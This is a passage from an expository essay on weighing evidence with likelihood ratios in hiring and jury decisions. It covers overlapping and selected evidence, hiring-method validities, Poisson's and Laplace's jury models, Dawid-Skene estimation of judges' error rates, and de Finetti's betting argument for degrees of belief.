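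Evidence can also mislead even when all the ratios are correct. On the member's figures, the three items together would count against 41 per cent of worthy candidates. Most of these would have a weak sample, a warm reference and no missed deadline, which gives a ratio of 0.96 and so counts only slightly against them. But about 12 per cent of all worthy candidates would have a much lower ratio.

*The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) describes a more general result of Turing's, which Good called "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". If the total weight of evidence is normally distributed, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. For example, when the evidence favours the true hypothesis by 9 decibans on average, a ratio of about 8, the standard deviation is also about 9, and the evidence will count against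 the true hypothesis roughly one time in six.

### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent both given H and given not-H. For example, among worthy candidates, those with strong work samples must be no more likely than the rest to have warm references, and the same must hold among unworthy candidates.

Referees who are independent in this sense still tend to praise the same people, even if they have never met, because each is more likely to praise a worthy candidate than an unworthy one. With the prior of 0.30 and nothing else in the file, the probability that a letter is warm is 0.59. If one letter is warm, the probability that a second is also warm rises to 0.62.

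When two pieces of evidence are not independent, Good's more general rule is that their combined weight is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given the first*. To weigh a second reference, the member has to judge how probable it was, under each hypothesis, once the first had been written.

If the candidate in the table receives a second warm reference, written independently of the first, its likelihood ratio is also 1.6, and it raises the member's belief from 0.45 to 0.57. But the second writer may have read the first letter and may simply repeat its verdict half the time. After a warm first letter, he would then write warmly about a worthy candidate with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, and about an unworthy one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The second letter's likelihood ratio would then be only 1.2.

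| How often the second referee repeats the first | Ratio for the second letter | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| Half the time | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| Always | 1.0 | 0.45 |

A cool second letter would keep its full ratio of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, because only a referee who had made up his own mind would write one after reading a warm letter. It would lower her belief to 0.25. A committee that knows its referees have talked to each other should therefore give more weight to their disagreements than to their agreements.

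Referees can also be dependent without any contact, because "not worthy" covers several kinds of candidate. Suppose half of all unworthy candidates fall just short and get warm letters with probability 0.7, while the other half fall far short and get them with probability 0.3. The average is 0.5, as in the table. After one warm letter, the near misses make up 70 per cent of the unworthy candidates, so the probability of a second warm letter is 0.58 and that letter's ratio is 0.8/0.58, or 1.38. The same happens with D'Agostini's boxes, where the first white ball multiplies the odds on the all-white box by 2.5 and the second by only 1.67.

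Sometimes earlier evidence makes later evidence stronger. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued that courts should not admit evidence that a husband had battered his wife, because batterers seldom murder their wives. I. J. Good replied that this overlooks that somebody has murdered this wife. Given the murder, and using the statistics Dershowitz quoted, Good put the odds at about 10 to 1 that a husband who had battered his wife about once a year was the murderer, before considering any other evidence.

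Counting the same fact twice is the extreme case of overlap. Once the member knows about the missed deadline, a second report of it has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero. If she marks the candidate down when she reads the employment record and again when a referee mentions the same deadline, she multiplies her odds by 0.4 twice and ends with a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.45.

This mistake is harder to spot when the fact is already part of the prior. Good argues that a juror should not base the initial odds of guilt on the fact that the accused is on trial, because the reasons he is there overlap with the evidence the court will hear. Poisson thought those reasons should put the prior above 1/2. A juror could follow Poisson consistently by considering only what the trial adds to what the officials already knew. But jurors seldom know what the officials knew, so Good's advice is safer.

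A committee faces the same problem with a shortlist. If 0.30 is the member's estimate of the share of shortlisted candidates who are worthy, it already reflects whatever got them shortlisted. A university degree that every candidate on the list has should not raise her belief again that any one of them is worthy.

### Evidence that somebody has selected

Candidates usually choose their own referees, and they choose people who will praise them. *Filtered Evidence*, on the discussion site LessWrong, defines filtered evidence as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences, 2007) gives the example of a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He may say only true things, but he chooses which ones to mention. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with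 diamonds are more likely to have one. A buyer who cannot inspect the box does not know which true facts the arguer has left out.

The member can allow for this by calculating the probability that the candidate could find a warm referee. Suppose the candidate has had three managers, each of whom would independently write a warm letter with the usual probabilities, and she knows which of them would and needs only one letter. The probability that at least one would write warmly is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, if she is worthy, and 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, if she is not. The ratio is therefore 1.13 instead of 1.6, and the member's final belief is 0.37 instead of 0.45. The same letter would have had a ratio of 1.6 if the committee had picked the manager at random. Warm letters from all three would have had a ratio of 1.6³, or 4.1, ignoring the mixture inside "not worthy".

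A cool letter from a referee she chose is very bad news, since it suggests that none of the three would write a warm one. Its ratio is 0.008/0.125, or about 1/16. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma* offers a rule of thumb for such cases. Anyone who receives an article arguing for a claim should become less confident in the claim if the evidence is weaker than they expected. Faint praise from a hand-picked referee can lower a candidate's chances in the same way.

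How a committee gets its evidence may itself be evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the conditions under which someone makes an observation are much more probable under one hypothesis than under a rival, those conditions belong with the evidence. If unworthy candidates are more likely to ask a committee not to contact their last employer, the request should count somewhat against the candidate. It should not count for much if many worthy candidates make the same request because their employers don't know they are leaving.

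### Finding a likelihood ratio in research on hiring

Research can replace some of these invented numbers. Psychologists describe how well a selection method works by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores have no linear relationship with performance, and a validity of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses the estimates that Sackett's group published in 2022. Structured interviews had the highest average validity, at 0.42. In these interviews, interviewers typically ask every candidate planned questions and score the answers in a standard way. Unstructured interviews had an average validity of 0.19.

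To turn a validity r into a likelihood ratio, assume that scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution. Let H be "she would be in the top half for performance" and let E be an above-median score. Then

P(E|H) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

P(E|not-H) = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

likelihood ratio = [π + 2 arcsin(r)] / [π − 2 arcsin(r)]

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Picture people as points in a round cloud, with score and performance measured along two lines through its centre. The cosine of the angle between the lines is r. A person is above the median on one measure and below it on the other only if their point lies in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. The wedges contain a fraction arccos(r)/π of the cloud, which equals 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π.

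For r = 0.42, the two probabilities are 0.638 and 0.362, a ratio of about 1.76. Someone who began with even odds would end with a degree of belief of 0.64 that the candidate belongs in the top half.

| Method | Average validity | Ratio for an above-median score |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 1.76 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 1.71 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 1.54 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 1.28 |

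The worked example used a ratio of 3 for a strong work sample, which now looks too high. Its inputs imply that 32 per cent of all candidates produce a strong sample. If "worthy" means the top 30 per cent for performance, a validity of 0.33 implies that the probability of a strong sample is about 0.46 for worthy candidates and 0.26 for the others, a ratio of about 1.8. (These probabilities have to be calculated numerically, because there is no simple formula for cut-offs other than the median.) With a ratio of 1.8, the final belief drops from 0.45 to 0.33. A ratio of 3 would require a validity of about 0.60, which is higher than even the older estimate of 0.54 for work samples.

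Validity also varies widely around the averages. Sackett and colleagues give an 80 per cent range of 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews in different settings, so the ratio could easily be anything from 1.26 to 2.70. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, suggest several reasons for the variation. There are as many as 18 ways to add structure to an interview, and employers use different combinations of them, averaging about six. Interviewers may also reward people for speaking well when the job does not require it. For example, a lively candidate for a tax accounting post may be rated above a more reserved one who knows more about tax. A committee that has never studied its own interviews can't tell where in the range their validity falls.

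The average correlations between scores and job performance have changed. Employers can measure performance only among the people they hired, whose scores usually vary less than those of all applicants, and this lowers the correlation. Researchers used to correct for this with figures from studies of applicants, but about 80 per cent of the studies tested existing employees, for whom the correction was usually too large. Sackett's group therefore made no correction where it saw no sound basis for one.

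An influential 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of structured interviews at 0.51. The estimate for cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found 0.22 in data from this century. Validities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.22 correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.03, 1.50 and 1.33.

The revised estimates have critics too. Bobko and colleagues objected to comparing corrected validities with uncorrected ones, and to comparing tests of a psychological trait with methods such as interviews that can measure many traits. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*. For now, 0.42 is a reasonable starting point for the validity of a structured interview, but a committee should not rely on the second decimal place.

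A committee cannot take one ratio from each row of the table and multiply them, because the methods' results are correlated. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the best combination of six common methods, including structured interviews and tests of cognitive ability, has a validity of 0.61. If the six were uncorrelated, their separate validities would combine to nearly 0.8.

These studies measure job performance, often through ratings, which is only a proxy for worth. Suppose 80 per cent of worthy people would be in the top half for rated performance. With a prior of 0.30, about 37 per cent of unworthy people must also be in the top half. If the interview is related to worth only through rated performance, the probability of an above-median interview is 0.58 for a worthy candidate and 0.46 for an unworthy one. The ratio therefore falls from 1.76 for performance to 1.25 for worth, though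 this result depends on the 80 per cent figure, which is invented.

The ratings are also noisy. Sackett and colleagues cite an average reliability of 0.46 for measures of managers' performance and 0.61 for other employees, where 1 would mean no random error. The published validities include a correction for this noise, but it cannot remove a bias that affects both the interview and the rating. Hough and Oswald point out in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that likability can influence both. If interviewers and supervisors favour the same charming people, interviews will predict ratings well even if charm has nothing to do with worth.

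## Estimating how reliable judges are when the truth is never seen

No one has sorted a committee's old files into worthy and unworthy candidates, so the committee cannot count how often its members said yes to each kind. Courts have no sorted record of guilty and innocent defendants either.

Having several judges assess the same cases can partly make up for never seeing the truth. Two judges who decided by tossing coins would agree about half the time. If two judges agree much more often than that, their votes must have something in common, and one explanation is that both can often tell who is worthy. On that assumption, how often they agree measures how well they can tell.

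### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three members, A, B and C, each say yes or no to the same 200 candidates. All three agree on 90 of them. A is the lone dissenter on 26, B on 42 and C on 42. So A agrees with B on 132 candidates, or 66 per cent, and with C equally often, while B and C agree on only 58 per cent.

Assume that each member has a fixed probability u of being right, whether or not the candidate is worthy, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two members agree when both are right or both are wrong:

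agreement between A and B = u_A × u_B + (1 − u_A) × (1 − u_B)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a neater form:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2u_A − 1) × (2u_B − 1)

The quantity 2u − 1 is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. For the pairs AB, AC and BC, the left-hand side is 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the figure for BC gives (2u_A − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right with probability 0.90. B and C are then each right with probability 0.70. The committee can calculate these probabilities without learning whether any candidate was worthy.

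Two members would not have been enough. If A and B agree 66 per cent of the time, their accuracies could be 0.90 and 0.70, but they could also both be 0.78. Even three members leave a second solution, because 0.64 has a negative square root as well as a positive one. If A were right with probability 0.10 and the others with probability 0.30, they would agree exactly as often.

Poisson showed in 1837 how to calculate the accuracy of each of three civil judges using only the number of times each one dissents. The French courts did not publish those numbers, so he illustrated the method with invented ones, though he had real figures for criminal juries.

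### Poisson's twelve jurors

Poisson's model of a jury has two unknowns. Each of the 12 jurors votes correctly with probability u, independently of the others, and the accused is guilty with prior probability k. ("Guilty" here means what Poisson called "convictable".) A guilty defendant gets exactly i votes to convict if i jurors are right and the other 12 − i are wrong. An innocent one gets them if i jurors are wrong and the rest are right. Adding the two cases gives

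P(i votes to convict) = C(12, i) × [k × uⁱ × (1 − u)¹²⁻ⁱ + (1 − k) × (1 − u)ⁱ × u¹²⁻ⁱ]

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i jurors out of 12. For i = 7 it is 792.

From 1825 to 1830, French juries could convict with the votes of seven of their twelve jurors. They tried 42,300 people and convicted 25,777, a proportion of 0.61 that hardly changed from year to year. To estimate how reliable jurors were, Poisson also needed the proportion convicted by exactly 7 to 5. The government had not published it, but in 1831 a new law required eight votes, and the conviction rate fell to 0.54. He took the difference, 0.07, as the proportion previously convicted 7 to 5. As a check, he found that professional judges, who had to review every 7 to 5 conviction, had reviewed 1,911 of 26,883 cases, which is also 0.07.

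With k at 0.64, different values of u would lead to these results:

| Probability that a juror is right | Share of accused convicted | Share convicted by 7 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

Reliable jurors seldom split 7 to 5, so the share of convictions by that narrow margin can be used to estimate u, the probability that a juror votes correctly. Poisson's exact solution was u = 0.7494 and k = 0.6391, where k is the probability before trial that the accused is guilty.

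The odds form of Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a 7 to 5 conviction is right. Each vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and each vote to acquit divides them by 3. Five votes on each side cancel, and the remaining two multiply the odds by 9. The prior odds are 0.64/0.36, or 1.78, so the posterior odds are 16, a probability of 0.94. Only the margin matters in this calculation, so a 2 to 0 vote would give the same probability.

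The two data points also fit u = 0.25 and k = 0.36, because replacing u by 1 − u and k by 1 − k only swaps the two terms in the formula. The example of the three committee members had a second solution for the same reason. Under this second solution, most French defendants would be innocent, each juror would be wrong three times out of four, and a 7 to 5 conviction would be right only 6 per cent of the time.

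Poisson rejected the mirror solution because he thought officials usually had good grounds for a prosecution and jurors were right more often than wrong. These assumptions are sensible, but they do not come from the votes. He made an exception for the political trials of the French Revolution, where he thought the mirror solution might be correct.

The reviews of narrow verdicts also test the model. It predicts that panels of five judges as accurate as jurors would disagree with about 290 of the 1,911 convictions, and the actual panels disagreed with 314. Poisson put the judges' accuracy at 0.74, almost the same as the jurors'. This is impressive for a model with two unknowns, although the mirror solution predicts the same number of disagreements.

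He also fitted the model separately to two kinds of crime. For crimes against property, u was 0.78 and a 7 to 5 conviction was right with probability 0.96. For crimes against the person, the figures were 0.68 and 0.84.

### Why Laplace found more errors

Laplace had earlier calculated that a 7 to 5 conviction is wrong with probability 0.29, almost five times Poisson's figure. His result caused a stir when France was debating its jury law. Hacking (1990), in *By what majority?*, quotes a speech of 14 August 1835 that put the chance of error at about one in four for 7 to 5 verdicts and one in eight for 8 to 4 verdicts. Listeners laughed, protested and interrupted the speaker.

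Laplace used no court records. He gave guilt and innocence equal prior probabilities and assumed that u could be anything from 1/2 to 1, with every value equally probable. Let x be the probability that a juror votes to convict. On these assumptions x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and it is above 1/2 if the accused is guilty and below 1/2 if not. The probability of error is therefore the probability that x is below 1/2, given that seven jurors out of 12 voted to convict:

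error = ∫₀^½ x⁷(1 − x)⁵ dx / ∫₀¹ x⁷(1 − x)⁵ dx = 2380/8192, or about 0.29

The same method gives a 1093/8192 chance of error for a vote of 8 to 4 and a 1/8192 chance for a unanimous one. *Concerning the Probability of the Judgments of Tribunals*, another chapter of Laplace's *Philosophical Essay*, recommends requiring at least nine jury votes to convict.

Besides rejecting the equal priors, Poisson objected that the formula would give the same answer for able and incompetent jurors. Changing the prior from 0.50 to 0.64 lowers Laplace's probability of error from 0.29 to 0.19, which accounts for less than half of the difference between their results. The rest comes from u, which Poisson estimated from thousands of trials and Laplace inferred from a single vote.

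In *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements, principalement en matière criminelle* (1835), Poisson added that an error rate of 2/7 would be less alarming than it sounded. Only 7 per cent of the accused were convicted by a vote of 7 to 5, so a defendant's risk of being wrongly convicted by that vote would be 2/7 × 7/100, or 1/50. On Poisson's own figures, the risk was about 1/240.

Poisson's use of data was a clear improvement, but Laplace was right that a close vote is a sign of a hard case, and jurors are less accurate in hard cases. Poisson noticed the link between close votes and hard cases too, but his fixed u makes no allowance for it. Suppose most 7 to 5 verdicts come from cases in which each juror is right with probability 0.60. The two extra votes then multiply the odds by 1.5², or 2.25, and the probability of guilt is 0.80 instead of 0.94.

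### Bienaymé's objection

Both calculations assume that a juror is as likely to be right about a guilty defendant as about an innocent one. The French statistician Bienaymé denied this in *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages* (1838). He argued that a juror takes special care before writing the "fatal yes" on a ballot but not before writing no, because an acquittal carries little risk. The probability of a mistake must therefore differ between the two kinds of defendant. This adds at least one unknown, and more if the probability also varies with the type of case. Bienaymé concluded that the published statistics could not provide enough equations to solve for all the unknowns, even approximately.

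The French data show how serious this is. Let a juror vote to convict with one probability if the accused is guilty and with another if the accused is innocent. There are now three unknowns and still only two figures to match, 0.61 and 0.07. Each row of this table matches both:

| Vote to convict if guilty | Vote to convict if innocent | Share of accused who are guilty | Share of 7 to 5 convictions that are right | Share of accused acquitted unanimously |
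|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.745 | 0.10 | 0.65 | over 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

The middle row is Poisson's solution. In the bottom row, jurors are quick to convict, and about two-thirds of the people they convict by 7 to 5 are innocent. So the 0.94 depends almost entirely on the assumption Bienaymé attacked, which Poisson's two figures do not support.

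A count of unanimous acquittals, had it been recorded, would have ruled out at least two of the three rows, since their predictions in the last column are very different. Bienaymé was right about the statistics of his time, but his objection is about a shortage of data and does not rule out the method.

### Counting the unknowns

Statisticians now call Poisson's model of a jury a latent class model. Each case belongs to a true class that nobody observes, such as guilty or innocent, and the statistician infers it from several fallible judgements. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its unknown quantities. A rough test is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data.

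Suppose each judge votes yes or no, with one probability of saying yes to a worthy candidate and another of saying yes to an unworthy one, as Bienaymé wanted. Each judge adds two unknowns, and the share of worthy candidates is one more. Two judges can produce four combinations of votes, but the frequencies of these combinations must add up to 1, so only three are independent.

| Who judges whom | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
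|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one group of candidates | 3 | 5 |
| Three judges, one group | 7 | 7 |
| Two judges, two groups | 6 | 6 |
| Four judges, one group | 15 | 9 |

Two judges rating one group give fewer observed frequencies than there are unknowns to estimate, however many candidates they see. Adding a third judge makes the two numbers equal. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes another way to do this, for doctors who want to evaluate a new test but have only an imperfect old one to compare it with. The doctors apply both tests to people from two populations with different rates of the disease. The second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own rate of disease.

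Two interviewers could use this design on internal and external applicants. Suppose they say yes at these rates:

| | Internal applicants | External applicants |
|---|---|---|
| First interviewer says yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second interviewer says yes | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Both say yes | 0.48 | 0.24 |

These six figures fit if 60 per cent of internal applicants and 20 per cent of external ones are worthy, the first interviewer says yes to 80 per cent of worthy applicants and 30 per cent of unworthy ones, and the second says yes to 90 per cent of worthy applicants and 40 per cent of unworthy ones. The only other solution is the same one with the labels "worthy" and "unworthy" swapped.

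The method works only if the two groups have different shares of worthy people, since otherwise the second group would just repeat the first group's three frequencies. According to *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), it also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the tests are independent given the true state. Assuming equal error rates is risky in hiring. Interviewers may well be kinder to colleagues they already know, and that kindness would then appear in the results as a difference in worth.

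Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a solution. If judge C answers by tossing a coin, C's answers add no information, and the problem is the same as with two judges. Every row of the table also still has a mirror-image solution, so we have to assume that the judges are, on the whole, better than chance.

When there are more frequencies than unknowns, the extra frequencies can be used to test the model. *Jury Size and Jury Verdicts* (Solomon, 1983) describes a version of Poisson's model with separate accuracies for guilty and innocent defendants. Solomon and Alan Gelfand fitted it to the first ballots of 225 American juries, published in Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966). They used maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the data most probable, and estimated that a juror was right with probability 0.86 about a guilty defendant and 0.92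 about an innocent one, and that 70 per cent of defendants were guilty.

The model fits the ballots badly, which weakens its apparent answer to Bienaymé. Those values imply about 26 unanimous first votes to convict and less than one 6 to 6 tie, but the juries had 43 and 10. In the model, jurors vote independently and with fixed accuracies, whereas real cases vary in difficulty. This variation produces more unanimous votes in easy cases and more even splits than the model allows, so its estimates of accuracy are doubtful.

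### The Dawid and Skene algorithm

Solving these equations by hand is impractical when there are many judges, or when different judges see different cases. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a general procedure. Dawid and Skene wanted to measure errors in patients' records, where several people may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their procedure estimates each person's error rates separately and allows more than two possible answers.

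It relies on a circular fact. Anyone who knew which candidates were worthy could easily calculate each member's error rates, and anyone who knew the error rates could use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probably each candidate is worthy. The algorithm starts with a guess and goes back and forth:

1. Give each candidate a starting probability of being worthy, such as the share of members who said yes.
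2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of a person, and calculate the share of worthy candidates and each member's error rates.
3. Use those figures in Bayes' theorem to calculate a new probability for each candidate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The documentation for a program that combines answers from online workers, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, describes the same alternation between true labels and workers' errors.

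In the earlier example of 200 candidates, suppose that each pattern of votes was as common as its reverse, so that all three members said yes to 45 candidates and no to another 45. A said yes to 45 candidates whom both colleagues also liked, 42 whom one colleague liked, and 13 whom neither did. With starting probabilities of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, these groups count as 45, 28 and 4.3 worthy candidates, or 77.3 in total. The starting probabilities for all 200 candidates add up to 100, so the first estimate of the probability that A says yes to a worthy candidate is 77.3/100, or about 0.77. The same calculation gives 0.75 for B and C.

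| Stage | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Probability of worth if B and C say yes and A says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.67 |
| Round 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Round 2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Round 3 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| End | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The algorithm first gives the judges almost equal weight, so it starts by following the majority. Since A agrees with the others more than they agree with each other, each round gives A a little more weight. By the end, A's no outweighs two yes votes, and 13 candidates whom a simple majority would have accepted come out as probably unworthy.

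Each round's estimates make the observed votes at least as probable as the previous round's did, and Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". It can still settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so users often run it from several starting points. Starting from the majority view normally avoids the mirror-image solution, in which the labels are swapped, because it assumes that most votes are right.

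The final error rates give the likelihoods the committee lacked. A says yes to 90 per cent of worthy candidates and 10 per cent of unworthy ones, so A's yes has a likelihood ratio of 9. The ratio for B and for C is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

### Tests without an answer key

William Batchelder and A. Kimball Romney came to the same problem from psychology and anthropology. An anthropologist may ask villagers which illnesses are contagious without knowing the answers accepted in that village. Batchelder and Romney's *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (1988) shows how to score each villager's answers and infer the accepted answers at the same time.

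In their model, a person knows the answer to a true-or-false question with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses. A guess is "true" with probability g. This gives

P("true" if the answer is true) = D + (1 − D) × g

P("true" if the answer is false) = (1 − D) × g

If people guess evenly, so that g is 1/2, a person with competence D is right with probability u = (1 + D)/2. Then D equals 2u − 1, the quantity in the formula for agreement between two committee members. A is right 90 per cent of the time and so has a competence of 0.80. On this account, A recognises the worth of 160 of the 200 candidates and gets half of the other 40 right by guessing.

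The guessing term, g, also describes Bienaymé's cautious juror, who acquits whenever he does not know. His g is 0, so he never convicts an innocent defendant but acquits every guilty one he is unsure about. Two equally competent jurors can therefore make opposite kinds of mistake.

The model assumes one key for everyone. A committee of at least four can test this. AB stands for 2 × agreement − 1 between A and B, and likewise for the other pairs. If a single key explains all the votes and people guess evenly, AB × CD must equal AC × BD, since both are the product of the same four competences. Suppose A and B look for brilliance while C and D look for reliability. AB and CD might then be 0.6 each, and AC and BD only 0.1. The products are 0.36 and 0.01, so the committee should conclude that its members are answering two different questions, and should not average their answers into one probability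 of worth.

### Judges and juries in American trials

Spencer applied these ideas to modern criminal trials, in which the jury's verdict and the judge's private opinion serve as two judgements of the same case. A study by the National Center for State Courts had asked judges in four American jurisdictions how they would have decided the trials that their juries were hearing. In 290 trials in 2000 and 2001 the results were as follows:

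| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would convict | 17.6% | 64.1% |

They agreed in 77 per cent of the cases, but both convict so often that they would agree in 62 per cent by chance.

If judge and jury are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the earlier formula gives (2u − 1)² = 2 × 0.769 − 1, so u is 0.87. The jury would then be wrong in about one trial in eight. Judge and jury agreed in 80 per cent of the trials that Kalven and Zeisel studied in the 1950s, and the same calculation gives 0.89 for those trials.

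Spencer argues that these figures are probably too high. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and every shared mistake counts as agreement. If shared influences added 6.5 percentage points to the agreement, the jury's accuracy would be 0.82, and if they added 11.5 points, it would be 0.78. Judges may also be more accurate than juries, which would lower the estimate for juries further.

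Two verdicts per case are not enough to show how the errors divide between innocent and guilty defendants, so Spencer added the judge's and jurors' ratings of the evidence as weak, medium or strong. This raised the number of possible combinations from four to 36. Using his preferred model, he estimated that 28 per cent of defendants were innocent. He also estimated that juries convicted 25 per cent of the innocent and acquitted 14 per cent of the guilty, while judges would have convicted 37 per cent of the innocent and acquitted 2 per cent of the guilty.

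Out of 100 such defendants, 28 are innocent, and the jury convicts 7 of them. The other 72 are guilty, and the jury acquits 10 of them. About one in ten of the jury's 69 convictions is therefore wrong. The jury's overall accuracy is 0.83, or 0.85 in a slightly more complicated version of the model.

These estimates are much less certain than they look. The standard error of the 25 per cent is 7 points, and the trials were not a random sample even of those four places. The choice of model matters more. Spencer rejected a simpler model, in which the evidence ratings have no direct link with guilt, because it fitted the data significantly worse. But that small change in assumptions lowers the estimated share of innocent defendants whom juries convict from 25 to 6 per cent.

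The two classes might also be closer to Poisson's "convictable" and "not convictable" than to what Spencer wanted, which was people who committed the crime and people who did not. Judge and jury may both acquit a guilty man because the prosecution's case is weak, and the model would then tend to put him among the innocent.

### A bias that all the judges share

Laplace wrote that unanimous judges are very probably right, provided that passions or ordinary prejudices do not affect them all at once. Every method described here needs a similar condition, because it assumes that the truth explains whatever the judges' votes have in common.

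Suppose A, B and C are responding to charm rather than worth. A judges correctly whether a candidate is charming 90 per cent of the time, and B and C each do so 70 per cent of the time. Half the candidates are charming and half are worthy, but the two traits are only loosely related, since 60 per cent of worthy candidates are charming and so are 40 per cent of unworthy ones. The 200 candidates would produce exactly the votes in the example, with 90 unanimous decisions and 26, 42 and 42 lone dissents. The committee would again calculate accuracies of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70. But A's true accuracy about worth is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58, and that of B and C is 0.54, which is only slightly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

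Further analysis of the votes cannot expose the mistake, because two classes called "charming" and "dull" fit the votes perfectly. Adding members with the same taste makes the problem worse, because a hundred of them would identify the charming candidates almost without error, and the committee would appear nearly infallible under the model. Paying the members for honest answers would not help either, because they sincerely believe that the charming candidates are worthy.

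A bias that only some members share is easier to find. If only A and B favour charm, they will agree with each other more than their agreement with C and D can explain, and the four-member test may detect this. It therefore helps somewhat if a committee chooses judges who are unlikely to share prejudices and gives them different evidence. For instance, one judge might see only the work sample and another only the interview.

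Detecting a bias that everyone shares requires comparing their judgements with a different kind of evidence. Spencer suggests designing studies of juries to include cases in which the correct verdict will later become known. DNA tests have sometimes shown, years after a trial, that a jury convicted the wrong person. A hiring committee has no check as good, since the supervisors who rate the people it hires may also favour charm.

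## What a degree of belief means when no bet on it can be settled

A committee member who has read the whole file may believe to degree 0.45 that the candidate is worthy. She will never find out whether she was right, so it is unclear what the 0.45 means. Condorcet gave an early answer in *Probabilité*, an encyclopaedia article of 1785. He defined the probability of an event as the number of equally possible combinations that produce it, divided by the number of all combinations. He wrote that this definition alone only names a fraction, but that people also think a fraction above 1/2 gives them a "motive to believe" in the event, which grows in proportion to the fraction.

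Condorcet defended this by imagining a very long series of judgements, each with a probability of, say, 0.75. Very probably, about three quarters of them will be true. The motive to believe any one of them therefore rests on the motive to trust a very high probability. He thought this motive was the same natural tendency that makes people expect the future to resemble the past. The tendency can mislead people who simply give in to it, but calculation measures it.

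Condorcet also described an urn with a billion white tickets and one black one. Either nobody has drawn a ticket yet, or someone has drawn and hidden a white one, or someone has drawn and hidden the black one. A person who has seen nothing should be equally confident of white in all three cases, although the color is undecided in the first, white in the second and black in the third. He concluded that the probability of an unknown event has no real link to reality.

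Nobody in this example ever has to reveal the ticket. The argument about a long series does not require anyone to check either, because it concerns how many judgements are true, whether or not anyone finds out. But it depends on the probabilities being correct, which is a reasonable assumption when someone has counted the tickets. The member's 0.45 comes from her opinions about references and work samples, and Condorcet's argument does not show why such opinions should follow the same rules as counted tickets.

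### Bets and sure losses

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti explained degrees of belief with bets. Flaminio and colleagues present de Finetti's version as a game between a bookmaker and a gambler. The bookmaker names a price between 0 and 1 for each claim, and the gambler then chooses a stake and a side. If the price is 0.70 and the stake is £100, a gambler who bets on the claim pays £70 and receives £100 if it is true. A gambler who bets against it receives £70 and pays £100 if it is true. The bookmaker does not know which side the gambler will take, so the sensible price is the one at which both sides look equally good to the bookmaker, and that price is the bookmaker's degree of belief in the claim.

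De Finetti added that the bookmaker has to price every claim and accept every bet, since otherwise the prices might not reflect sincere beliefs. The sums also have to be small, because an extra pound matters less to people as they get richer.

Suppose the committee member acts as bookmaker and sets a price of 0.70 for "worthy" and 0.50 for "not worthy". The gambler makes her buy a ticket on each that pays £100 if it wins. She pays £120, exactly one ticket wins, and she gets £100, so she loses £20 whatever the truth is. If her prices had been 0.50 and 0.40, the gambler would have bought both tickets from her for £90 and collected £100.

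She avoids this only if her prices add up to 1. Let p be her price for H and 1 − p her price for not-H, and let v be 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. If the gambler bets stakes of S on H and T on not-H, the bookmaker's balance is

S(p − v) + T[(1 − p) − (1 − v)] = (S − T)(p − v)

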